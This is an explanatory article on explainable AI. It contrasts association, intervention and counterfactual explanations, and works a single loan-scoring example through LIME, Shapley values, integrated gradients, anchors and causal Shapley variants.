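# Explainable AI, counterfactual explanations and causal understanding

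## What an explanation of a model's decision can be about

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain why a model produced a particular output. Banks, hospitals, employers and courts use such models to help decide who gets a loan, a treatment, a job or bail. Researchers were already working on explanations for rule-based systems in the 1980s, but *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) traces the field in its present form to 2016. That year, the American defence research agency DARPA launched a funding programme for it, and the European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which many people read as granting a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Researchers still disagree about what an explanation is, partly because people ask for one when they want answers to different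 questions.

A trained model is a function that takes a list of values describing a case (the inputs, or features) and returns an output, such as a score or a category. Training fixes the function by adjusting a set of numbers, the weights or parameters, until the outputs come close to the known answers in the training data. The owner of a model can print out every weight, but for any model of useful size, people can't understand the model from the printout. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from three inputs, and even that network had 941 weights. Deep networks at the time had more than ten million, and some models now have billions, while human working memory holds around seven items.

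One response is to use only models that a person can read directly. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) points out that readability depends more on a model's size than on its type, because a deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. The other response is a post-hoc explanation, in which a separate procedure accounts for the model's output after training. Lipton compares this to how people explain their own choices even though nobody can read the workings of their brains.

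People's accounts of their own choices are sometimes wrong, and explanations of a model's decisions can be too. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it agrees with what the model does. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) separates this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to humans, and warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) argues that post-hoc explanations can never be completely faithful, because if a simple stand-in matched the original model everywhere, the original would have been readable to begin with. A stand-in that agrees with the model on 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%, and even where the outputs agree, it may rely on completely different features.

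### A refused loan

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, work with a loan model small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, annual salary and bank balance, both in dollars:

score = salary + 5 × balance − 225,000

The bank grants the loan if the score is zero or above. The applicant earns 75,000 and has 25,000 in the bank, so her score is 75,000 + 5 × 25,000 − 225,000 = −25,000, and the bank refuses. Either 5,000 more in the account or 25,000 more in salary would alone have raised her score to exactly zero.

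A one-line formula needs no post-hoc explanation, but it is a useful example because anyone can check a proposed explanation of the refusal against it. It also shows that the argument against post-hoc explanation is strong when the explanation is a stand-in for the whole model, but much weaker when it is a small claim such as "with 5,000 more in the bank and the same salary, the model would have granted this loan". That claim leaves out most of what there is to know about the model, yet it is exactly true, and running the model once more confirms it.

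### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of questions about how quantities depend on one another. *Position* (Karimi, 2026) sorts the questions people ask AI systems into the same three levels.

Questions of association are about what we can infer about one quantity from another in data collected without intervention. For example, if applicants with large balances tend to have large salaries in the bank's records, then a balance of 30,000 is evidence of a salary above 75,000.

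An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable to a value from outside, regardless of what usually causes it. If an aunt pays 5,000 into the applicant's account, the intervention is do(balance = 30,000), and the applicant's salary stays at 75,000. The pattern in the records is real, but using it to predict how the gift will affect her salary gives the wrong answer.

A counterfactual concerns a case that has already turned out one way. This applicant earns 75,000 and has saved 25,000. What would her balance have been if she had earned 85,000? The records alone cannot settle this, because they contain no second version of her with a higher salary. An answer requires a structural causal model: a set of equations saying how each variable arises from its causes and from unobserved influences, together with a probability distribution over those influences. Karimi and colleagues suppose a world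 in which people save 30% of their salary:

balance = 0.3 × salary + U

U stands for everything else that affects a person's balance, such as an inheritance, a sick parent or thrift. The calculation has three steps, called abduction, action and prediction.

1. Infer U from what the applicant's record shows: 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = 2,500.
2. Set her salary to 85,000, leaving U alone.
3. Work out the consequences. Her balance would have been 25,500 + 2,500 = 28,000, and her score 85,000 + 140,000 − 225,000 = 0. She would have got the loan.

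The first step distinguishes the counterfactual from a plain intervention. Suppose U averages zero across all applicants. An intervention that set everyone's salary to 85,000 would then produce an average balance of 25,500, and a person with that balance would score −12,500 and fail. Our applicant passes because her U is 2,500 rather than zero.

All of this depends on the savings equation, which we have assumed is true. For real people, someone would have to estimate the 0.3. Karimi and colleagues can recover an individual's U only by assuming that the equations are fully known and that no hidden factor influences more than one variable. Family wealth, for example, would violate the second assumption if it raised both a person's salary and her savings.

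### Causes of the output and causes in the world

The three steps above showed that the applicant would have got the loan on a salary of 85,000. But if we rerun the bank's model with the salary changed to 85,000 and the balance left at 25,000, the score is 85,000 + 125,000 − 225,000 = −15,000, which is a refusal. Both answers are correct. They differ because a person who earns more also saves more, but changing the salary entered into the model doesn't change the balance.

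An input is a cause of the output if changing it, with the other inputs held fixed, changes what the model returns. Salary and balance are both causes of the output. This fits the definition of a direct cause that *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding* (Baron, 2023) takes from the philosopher James Woodward: X directly causes Y if some intervention on X changes Y, or its probabilities, while everything else stays fixed. A cause in the world is a real factor that, when changed, changes other real factors or the outcome the model tries to predict, which for a lender is repayment. In the savings equation, salary is a cause of savings in the world. We can't tell from either equation whether salary or savings affects repayment.

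Karimi treats the model and the world as two separate structural causal models. The first is much easier to study, because the model's owner can change an input and run it again as often as she likes, with very little effort. Finding the world's equations takes experiments or strong assumptions, and even unlimited observational data often fit several causal structures equally well.

A person can therefore know what causes a model's output without knowing what causes what in the world, and vice versa. The developer who wrote the bank's formula knows everything about what causes its output. She still couldn't say what a pay rise would do for this applicant, because the formula would be the same even if nobody saved any of a rise. An economist could have established the savings equation and know exactly who repays and why, but if he has never seen the bank's model, he can't tell whether it uses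 the balance at all.

The bank's past decisions might not help him either. Suppose U were 2,500 for every applicant. The score would then reduce to 2.5 × salary − 212,500, and the rule "grant if the salary is at least 85,000" would agree with the bank's model on every past applicant. Someone who took that rule for an explanation would wrongly conclude that a gift of 5,000 could not change the decision. To expose the mistake, he would have to submit an application unlike any in the records, with a salary of 75,000 and a balance of 30,000. Like the earlier unfaithful stand-in, the rule matches the model's outputs but is wrong about which features the model uses.

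People can mistake a cause of a model's output for a cause in the world. Lipton describes a model, built by Caruana and colleagues, that gave pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because doctors treated asthmatic patients more aggressively and more of them survived. But asthma itself did not protect patients, and a hospital that used the model for triage would have withdrawn the treatment that produced the pattern. In an example closer to the loan, people can improve their debt ratio, one of the inputs to a credit score, by asking for higher credit limits while spending as before. This raises their score without changing their ability to repay.

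Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed 181 studies that used the two most popular post-hoc explanation tools and found that about 42.5% made the same mistake of reading the results as evidence about the data and not just about the model. They then ran the tools on simulated data, where they knew the true relationships. The explanations recovered the direction and relative strength of those relationships only when the model had high predictive accuracy. Even with an accurate model, the explanations could still be wrong about the data, because equally accurate models could rely on different features, especially when the features were correlated.

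The confusion is easy to make because two fields use the word "counterfactual" differently. *From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025) compares the two uses. In causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect, researchers fix the "if" and estimate the "then", for example whether race affects an applicant's chance of a job interview. In explainable AI, they fix the "then" and look for the "if", such as which changes to a résumé would have turned a predicted rejection into an invitation. Shmueli and colleagues class the relationship in explainable AI as correlation, while Baron treats it as causal. They disagree less than it seems, because the model's formula comes from correlations in the training data that may have nothing to do with causes in the world, but once the model is trained, its inputs determine its output.

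Wachter and colleagues give an example that distinguishes the two. Somebody might trust a person because that person is a Capricorn. The star sign explains the trust, because the trust would vanish without it, but it doesn't make anyone trustworthy.

### What the reader comes to understand

A faithful explanation may not help its reader understand the model, and a satisfying one may teach nothing true. Perceived understanding is a user's own report of having understood, while demonstrated understanding is shown by performance, such as correctly predicting what the model will do. Baron similarly distinguishes perceived understanding from genuine understanding, which he says requires true beliefs about causes and the ability to draw accurate inferences from them. An explanation may please people merely because it sounds familiar or contains a clear plan.

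If the bank tells the applicant that her savings were too low, she may well say that she understands. We can test this by asking her whether someone with a salary of 90,000 and a balance of 26,000 would get the loan. Both figures are higher than hers, but the model's score for that person is −5,000, which is still a refusal. If she predicts a loan, she understood the decision less well than she thought.

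Simulatability measures how well someone who has the explanation can predict the model's output on other inputs. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, contrast it with faithfulness, which concerns how well the explanation fits the model, regardless of the user. Lipton, writing a decade earlier, used the term differently, calling a model simulatable if a person could step through its every calculation in reasonable time. A high simulatability score means little without a comparison group that has no explanation. When Poché and colleagues used language models in place of human users, the language models correctly predicted more than 70% of the model's outputs on several datasets without an explanation, knowing only the task and the names of the categories. Some researchers want a measure that focuses on causes, which they call causability.

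### What people want explanations for

Wachter and colleagues set three aims for explaining a decision to the person who receives it. The explanation should help her understand why the decision was made, give her grounds to contest it, and show her what she could change to get a better result from the current model in future. They proposed these aims partly because the law offered little guidance. The GDPR mentions an explanation only once, in a non-binding recital.

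The aims require different knowledge. To understand the refusal, the applicant needs to know causes of the output, and a true but partial account may suffice. Contesting the refusal can require more. If the bank recorded a balance of 25,000 when she had 30,000, one sentence about the balance is enough to show that the error caused the refusal. But if she suspects that her age or race counted against her, a partial list of causes will not settle the question, because it may omit the one she is looking for. Baron concludes that a person in her position needs a complete account of what caused the output.

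To change the outcome, the applicant also needs to know how salary, savings and other factors affect one another. Wachter and colleagues deliberately left a causal model of this out of their explanations, arguing that accurate ones are hard to build and that explanations can be useful without them. Karimi and colleagues reply that such explanations show people where they need to get to but not how to get there. In the loan example, the formula alone gives a required salary of 100,000, but adding the savings equation lowers it to 85,000.

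## The main kinds of explanation method

The refusal comes from one short formula, but there are at least ten kinds of explanation for it. One kind would give the applicant a number for each input, another a rule, and another a list of past applicants like her. Chou, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, review several attempts to classify such methods. Most of these classifications combine some of four distinctions.

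A model may be readable by design, or it may need a post-hoc explanation. An explanation is local if it covers one decision and global if it covers the whole model. A method is model-agnostic if it only requires running the model on chosen inputs, which works for any model. It is model-specific if it requires access to the internals of one family of models, such as neural networks. The results may be numbers, curves, rules, examples, concepts or counterfactuals.

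| Method | Question | Type | Scope | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable model | What is the whole rule? | By design | Whole model | Itself | Formula, rules or tree |
| LIME | Which inputs matter close to this case? | Post-hoc | One decision | Any | Numbers |
| Shapley values | How far did each input move this output from the average? | Post-hoc | One decision | Any | Numbers |
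| Gradient saliency | Which inputs is this output most sensitive to? | Post-hoc | One decision | Mainly neural networks | Numbers, often a heat map |
| Integrated gradients | How far did each input move this output from a chosen baseline? | Post-hoc | One decision | Mainly neural networks | Numbers |
| Partial dependence | How does the average output change with one input? | Post-hoc | Whole model | Any | Curve |
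| Anchors | Which conditions almost guarantee this output? | Post-hoc | One decision | Any | Rule |
| Similar examples | Which known cases resemble this one? | Post-hoc | One decision | Any | Cases |
| Concept activation vectors | Does a concept such as "striped" raise the score for a class? | Post-hoc | One class of outputs | Neural networks | A score per concept |
| Counterfactual explanation | Which different input would have changed the output? | Post-hoc | One decision | Any | An altered case |

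### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. LIME relies on the idea that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply in the neighbourhood of one case. It fits a small stand-in model to that neighbourhood in four steps.

1. Break the case into parts that a person can recognise. For a text these are its words, and for an image they are patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
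2. Make many altered copies of the case, 5,000 for example, by removing parts at random, and run the model on each copy.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a linear one, to the outputs, so that errors on the nearest copies count most. Its coefficients are the explanation.

In symbols, LIME picks from a class of simple models the one, g, that minimises

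L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f is the original model, z is an altered copy of the original case x, and z′ is that copy written as a row of ones for the parts present and zeros for the parts absent. The weight is π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D is the distance between x and z, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as that distance grows. L therefore measures how badly g imitates f near x. Ω(g) penalizes complexity, and Ribeiro and colleagues use it to limit g to a fixed maximum number of parts.

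One test of LIME used a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on messages held back from training. For one message, the words with the largest weights included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The accuracy figure did not reveal this, and a classifier that relied on such coincidences would do badly on messages from elsewhere.

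The loan model's inputs are already amounts that a person can recognise, so we can vary them directly. Because the score is linear, LIME recovers the formula's own weights, 1 per dollar of salary and 5 per dollar of balance, however wide the neighbourhood. If we run LIME on the bank's yes-or-no decision instead, the weights depend on the width. The bank refuses every altered application within a few hundred dollars of the applicant's figures, so a neighbourhood that narrow gives both inputs a weight of zero. A wider neighbourhood includes some granted loans, and the weights become positive. LIME does not determine which width is right. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, give LIME's neighbourhood as an example of a setting that changes the explanation without having a clear meaning.

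Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge other limits. If a model classifies sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no list of present and absent patches can explain why, because the tone is in every patch. If the model is highly nonlinear even near the case being explained, no linear stand-in will be faithful to it. They suggest measuring how well the stand-in g fits the altered copies and showing the user that figure too.

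### Shapley values

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing a team's winnings among players whose contributions depend on who else is playing. Several researchers later applied the rule to machine-learning models, treating the features as players and the model's output as the winnings. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) then brought these variants together under the name SHAP.

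The calculation starts from the model's average output. We then reveal this applicant's features one at a time and note how much each one changes the expected output. A feature's effect can depend on which features came before it, so we repeat the exercise for every possible order and take the average:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

M is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i. v(S) is the output we expect when we know only the features in S. The fraction is the share of the M! orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

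Suppose the bank's applicants have an average income of 80,000 and an average balance of 30,000. The average score is then 80,000 + 150,000 − 225,000 = +5,000, which would be enough for a loan. Our applicant has an income of 75,000 and a balance of 25,000, and we can reveal these two facts in only two orders.

- Salary first: the expected score falls from 5,000 to 0, a change of −5,000. Revealing the balance then takes it to −25,000, a change of −25,000.
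- Balance first: the expected score falls from 5,000 to −20,000, a change of −25,000. Revealing the salary then takes it to −25,000, a change of −5,000.

Salary therefore contributes −5,000 and the balance −25,000. Adding these to the average score of +5,000 gives her score of −25,000. Both orders give the same contributions because the formula is linear. In any linear model, a feature's contribution is its weight times the difference you get by subtracting its average from its value, provided that unrevealed features are kept at their overall averages.

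These numbers account for the 30,000-point gap between her and the average applicant, not the 25,000-point gap between her and the bank's threshold. The balance's contribution equals her score only by coincidence. If other applicants had held 35,000 on average, the balance would have contributed −50,000, even though her application and the bank's formula would have been the same.

Lundberg and Lee argue for Shapley values using three properties. The contributions should add up to the output. A feature that is missing from the case should get zero. If the model changes so that a feature's effect grows or stays the same in every combination with the others, its contribution should not shrink. They show that among methods that assign each feature a number and add the numbers up, only Shapley values have all three properties. LIME is also such a method, but with its usual weights it violates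 the first property, the third, or both. But with no complexity penalty and one particular set of weights, LIME's regression returns Shapley values exactly. Lundberg and Lee call this version Kernel SHAP. Its weights have little to do with how near a copy is to the original case, since a copy with one part present counts as much as a copy with one part missing.

Exact calculation soon becomes impractical, because thirty features already have more than a billion subsets. Kernel SHAP works from a sample of them.

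The proof also does not specify how to define v(S), the model's output when some features are missing. One option is to replace the missing features with values drawn from all applicants. Another is to draw only from applicants who match on the known features, so that a low salary lowers the expected balance. The two options agree when the features are independent, but can otherwise give different Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by the second option, then assume independence to simplify the computation, which makes it equivalent to the first. We also assumed independence in the loan calculation above.

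### Gradients

Backpropagation, the procedure used to train neural networks, can also compute how the output responds to a tiny change in each input. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used this to explain image classifiers. In a linear model, the size of a pixel's weight shows how much that pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image. The weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels, and one backward pass through the network computes them all. A saliency map shows the sizes of these derivatives as brightness, so the brightest pixels are the ones where a small change would affect the score most.

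Saliency maps often highlight the object in a picture. Simonyan and colleagues used them to locate objects in a 2013 contest, with a network trained only on image labels, and got 46.4% of the images wrong. The winner, whose system was trained on marked locations, got 29.9% wrong. But locating an object doesn't explain why the network chose a label. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* includes a picture of a dog for which the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same.

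Gradients can also miss an input that plainly matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a saliency map would give x no importance, even though the output would be 0 without it. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x:

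IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The integral is one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the full change of 1. In general, the contributions add up to the difference between the output at x and the output at the baseline. Between 20 and 300 gradient computations are usually enough to approximate the integral.

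Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a neutral output, such as a black image for an object classifier. For the loan, a neutral application would be one that scores exactly zero. Many applications do, and using different ones as the baseline can give different contributions, all correctly calculated. With a baseline of 75,000 in salary and 30,000 in the bank, the balance contributes −25,000 and salary contributes nothing. If the baseline is instead 100,000 in salary and 25,000 in the bank, salary contributes −25,000 and the balance contributes nothing.

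Methods can give different answers even with the same baseline. Take the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of zero for both inputs and actual values of x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. Integrated gradients attribute the whole output to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values attribute half to each input, because when the inputs are switched from zero to their actual values one at a time, the output rises only at the second switch, whichever input goes first. Sundararajan and colleagues themselves call the preference for one answer over the other "somewhat subjective".

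Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace most such disagreements to five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, which baseline to use, which path to follow from it, which altered cases count as near, and, for methods that pass a score backwards through a network, how each layer divides it. They cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that both put the features in the same order. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and they ask researchers to report these choices along with the numbers. The loan example supports this, since the balance's share of the blame ranged from all to nothing though the model stayed the same.

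### Curves, rules, examples and concepts

A partial dependence plot shows how the model's average output changes as one feature changes. The chapter *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)* in Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning* defines it as the expected output when we fix the chosen feature and average over the others. To draw it for the balance b, we enter the same b for every applicant, keep their real salaries, average the scores, and repeat for other values of b. With an average salary of 80,000, the plot is the line 5b − 145,000, which crosses zero at a balance of 29,000. The line for our applicant alone is 5b − 150,000, which crosses zero at 30,000, so the average line would mislead her by 1,000 dollars. *Feature Effects*, a chapter of an online course from LMU Munich, describes a problem that arises when features are correlated. The procedure then creates applicants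 unlike any in the data, such as someone with a tiny salary and an enormous balance, and the model's output for them may mean little.

Rules can be easier to apply than numbers. LIME's weights hold only near one case, and the user can't tell how near. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) replaces the weights with an if-then rule whose conditions show where it applies. A rule is an anchor for a decision if the case satisfies it and the model gives the same output for nearly all other cases that satisfy it, at least 95% in the paper's experiments. That share is the rule's precision, and the share of all cases to which the rule applies is its coverage. The algorithm adds one condition at a time, testing each candidate on sampled cases until the precision is high enough. For a model of loans on the Lending Club website, one anchor was a credit score of 649 or less, which almost guaranteed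 that the model would predict a bad loan. For scores between 649 and 699, the rule also needed a condition on the size of the loan.

For our applicant, "salary at most 75,000 and balance at most 25,000" is a perfect anchor, because the bank refuses everyone it covers. "Balance at most 25,000" covers more people, and it is also an anchor if at least 95% of them earn less than 100,000. Whether this second rule is an anchor therefore depends partly on who applies to the bank, even though the rule is supposed to explain the model.

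Example-based explanations show the user similar cases. The bank might point to an earlier applicant with a salary of 74,000 and a balance of 26,000, whom it also refused. Such examples are easy to understand, but the user has to work out which similarities mattered. Someone must also decide beforehand how to measure similarity. A related technique, data attribution, looks for the training examples that influenced the model's behaviour, which may not be the ones most similar to the case being explained.

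Explaining an image classifier in terms of its inputs is difficult because people don't think about images pixel by pixel. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) presents a method that explains a network in terms of concepts the user chooses. To test whether stripes matter for the class "zebra", the user collects pictures of striped things, perhaps only 30, and a set of random pictures. The method passes both sets through the network, records the activations (the numbers that one of its layers produces), and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The direction from "random" to "striped" in the space of activations is called the concept activation vector. The method then calculates the share of zebra pictures for which a small step in that direction would raise the zebra score.

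Any set of pictures yields a direction, even if the pictures have nothing in common. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and discard a concept unless its scores differ consistently from one half. A concept can also contain more than its name suggests. When they sorted pictures of stripes by similarity to the concept "CEO", pinstripes ranked highest, presumably because of the suits and ties in the example photographs.

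### Where the categories overlap

The distinctions in the table are not always clear-cut. Chou and colleagues treat "model-agnostic" as another name for "post-hoc", but a saliency map is post-hoc and not model-agnostic, because it requires access to the network's gradients. SHAP can be model-agnostic or model-specific. Kernel SHAP works on any model, and Lundberg and Lee also offer faster versions for particular kinds of model, such as deep networks.

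Local explanations can be combined into global ones. A partial dependence plot is the average of one curve per applicant, and the LIME paper includes a procedure for choosing a small, varied set of cases whose explanations together give an overview of the whole model. The forms of result also overlap. The numbers LIME returns make up a small model that the reader could run on new inputs. When integrated gradients start from an application on the bank's threshold, that baseline is also a counterfactual, because the bank would have granted it.

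### Models readable by design

The division between readable models and post-hoc explanations has caused the most argument. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that developers should build readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining unreadable ones afterwards. The usual objection is that readable models are less accurate. Rudin calls this a myth, at least for data with meaningful columns such as age, income or number of past arrests, where simple and complex models tend to perform about equally well once the data is properly prepared.

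She worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models, correcting the data errors this revealed and training again produced much larger gains. Her experience suggests that making models readable can increase their accuracy.

Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial model that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, but a readable model with three rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, predicts rearrest about as accurately. With so many factors, a 1% error rate in filling in the questionnaire would put at least one mistake in more than half of the questionnaires. COMPAS also doesn't account for how serious the current crime is, and a judge who can't read the model may not know to consider this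 separately.

To explain COMPAS scores post hoc, the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to them. It found that race helped to predict the scores even after allowing for age and criminal history, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems not to be linear, so a linear approximation might use race even if COMPAS does not. The salary-only rule in the loan example failed in a similar way.

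The main reply to Rudin concerns models that handle text and images. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote in the anchors paper that almost no readable system of rules suits such data, because it has too many features. Moshkovitz, Rudin and colleagues prefer readable models where feasible but add that many modern models, including large language models, have no known readable form. For such models, post-hoc methods are often the only tools available.

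*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as interpretable by design if its readable parts lie on the path of the computation, so that changing them directly changes the output. A concept bottleneck model, for example, first predicts a set of named concepts and then computes its output from those concepts alone. Accuracy suffers if the list of concepts omits something useful, so many designers add a side channel for unnamed information. The paper still classes these hybrids as interpretable by design, though people can follow only the part of the computation that goes through the named concepts. It found that, as of April 2026, researchers had tested most such designs only at small or moderate scale.

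Four months later, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) described Steerling-8B, a Guide Labs language model with about eight billion parameters. Its concept module, built from a library of more than 33,000 concepts, sits just before the output layer. The contributions of the module's parts add up exactly to the score of each possible next piece of text. Training also included examples of missing text, so an attribution can use a baseline that the model has encountered. On average, Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. In smaller test models, the penalty for adding concepts stayed roughly fixed as computation grew.

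This weakens the claim that language models can't be readable by design, but "readable" means less here than it does for a list of three rules. A user can see which concepts raised a word's score, and can turn a concept up or down. But a large neural network still computes how strongly each concept applies, and some of the information still passes through an unnamed channel. Rudin's argument still applies to decisions like our applicant's, because the difficulty of building a readable language model gives a bank no reason to use an unreadable model for a few columns of numbers.

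### What researchers study and what practitioners use

Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Concept-based explanation was the most common topic, at 31% of the papers. Mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computations inside a network, accounted for 19%, feature attribution for 18%, and data attribution for only 2%. The small gap between mechanistic interpretability and feature attribution means little, because the categories overlap and the language model's answers matched the researchers' 88% of the time in a spot check of 25.

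Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods in a recent project. Of these, 24 (70.6%) had used feature attribution, and they named 16 different techniques. When asked why they had chosen a method, 52.9% of all respondents mentioned ease of implementation or good documentation, 47.1% popularity, and 29.4% rigorous research behind it. Another 23.5% said they had not known which method to choose. The sample is small, and people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer.

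## What feature attributions do and do not say about causes

A Shapley value depends on what we assume about the features we haven't revealed yet. The loan calculation that gave salary −5,000 and the balance −25,000 assumed that an unknown balance was the average, 30,000, even when we knew that the applicant earns less than average. But if people save 30% of their salary, someone who earns 5,000 below the average should also have 1,500 less in the bank. In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) call values that ignore such links marginal Shapley values.

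Heskes and colleagues therefore let the known features act on the unknown ones. They define the expected score as

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

We set the features in S to the applicant's values by intervention, let the other features respond, and average the score. For the loan, we keep the average salary of 80,000 and the average balance of 30,000, so U, the part of a balance that salary doesn't explain, averages 6,000. The order in which we reveal the features now matters.

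- Salary first: setting the salary to 75,000 lowers the expected balance to 28,500. The expected score falls from 5,000 to 75,000 + 142,500 − 225,000 = −7,500, a change of −12,500. Her actual balance then takes the score to −25,000, a change of −17,500.
- Balance first: setting the balance to 25,000 changes nobody's salary, so the expected score falls to −20,000, a change of −25,000. Her salary then accounts for the last −5,000.

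Averaging over the two orders gives the causal Shapley values, −8,750 for salary and −21,250 for the balance. Salary's value combines a direct effect of −5,000, which is the same in both orders, and an indirect effect through savings. The indirect effect is −7,500 when salary comes first and zero when it comes second, so it averages −3,750.

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, drop the averaging and use only the orders in which known causes come before their effects. In the loan example, only the order with salary first remains, which gives −12,500 for salary and −17,500 for the balance. The balance figure is easy to interpret. People who earn 75,000 have 28,500 in the bank on average, the applicant has 3,500 less, and the formula multiplies each dollar by five.

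Lundberg and Lee's original definition fills in an unknown feature using applicants who share the known ones, whatever the reason the features are related. Suppose that applicants whose balance is 5,000 below average also earn 5,000 less than average. Then, once we know her balance is 25,000, we already expect a salary of 75,000 and a score of −25,000, so learning her salary second doesn't change the expected score. Averaging this with the case where we learn her salary first gives the conditional Shapley values, −6,250 for salary and −23,750 for balance.

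| Shapley value | What we assume about an unknown feature | Salary | Balance | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | It stays at its overall average | −5,000 | −25,000 | How far did each number entered into the model move the score? |
| Conditional | It is typical of applicants with the known features | −6,250 | −23,750 | How much does learning each number change the score we expect? |
| Causal | It responds to the known features that cause it | −8,750 | −21,250 | How far does each real factor move the score, including through the other? |
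| Asymmetric | As in the conditional version, but causes always come first | −12,500 | −17,500 | How much of the gap goes back to salary, and how much remains once we know it? |

Every row adds up to the same 30,000-point gap between this applicant and the average one. The model and the applicant are the same in every row. All eight numbers are correct for the questions they were calculated to answer, but none of those questions is about repayment.

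### The model's inputs or the world's features

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue that only marginal Shapley values explain the model. Their example is the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, which does not depend on x₂, in data where both inputs are 0 or 1 and always equal. If x₂ = 1, then x₁ must also be 1, so learning x₂ first raises the expected output from one half to 1. Learning it second adds nothing. The conditional Shapley value of x₂ is the average of these two gains, which is one quarter. If x₂ were the applicant's sex, an auditor might accuse the bank of using sex in its model when it does not.

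Janzing and colleagues avoid this by distinguishing a person's real features from the numbers entered into the model. Intervening on one of these numbers doesn't change the distribution of the others, which is the marginal assumption. On this view, the marginal values are already causal, and computing them requires no causal knowledge beyond the fact that the inputs determine the output.

They also ran simulations with linear models, in which the marginal values had much smaller errors than the conditional ones. But they defined a feature's true contribution as its weight times its distance from the average, which for a linear model is the marginal Shapley value itself. The result is therefore weak support for marginal values, since it depends on accepting that definition.

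The case for conditioning is that marginal values, like partial dependence plots, depend on the model's outputs for people who can't exist. In the census data that Frye and colleagues used, mixing one person's entries with another's can produce a husband who has never married. They therefore condition on the data, and then add whatever they know about the causal order.

They trained a network on the census data to predict whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. They put age, sex, native country and race before eight features that these might influence, such as education, occupation and marital status. With ordinary Shapley values, sex made a fairly small contribution to the network's accuracy. When the possible causes came first, sex made the largest contribution, about 3 percentage points. The network was right 85% of the time, but always guessing the larger class would have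 been right 76% of the time, so the features could add only a little accuracy. Sex predicted income mostly through marital status, occupation and hours of work, and the ordinary method had attributed its contribution to those features.

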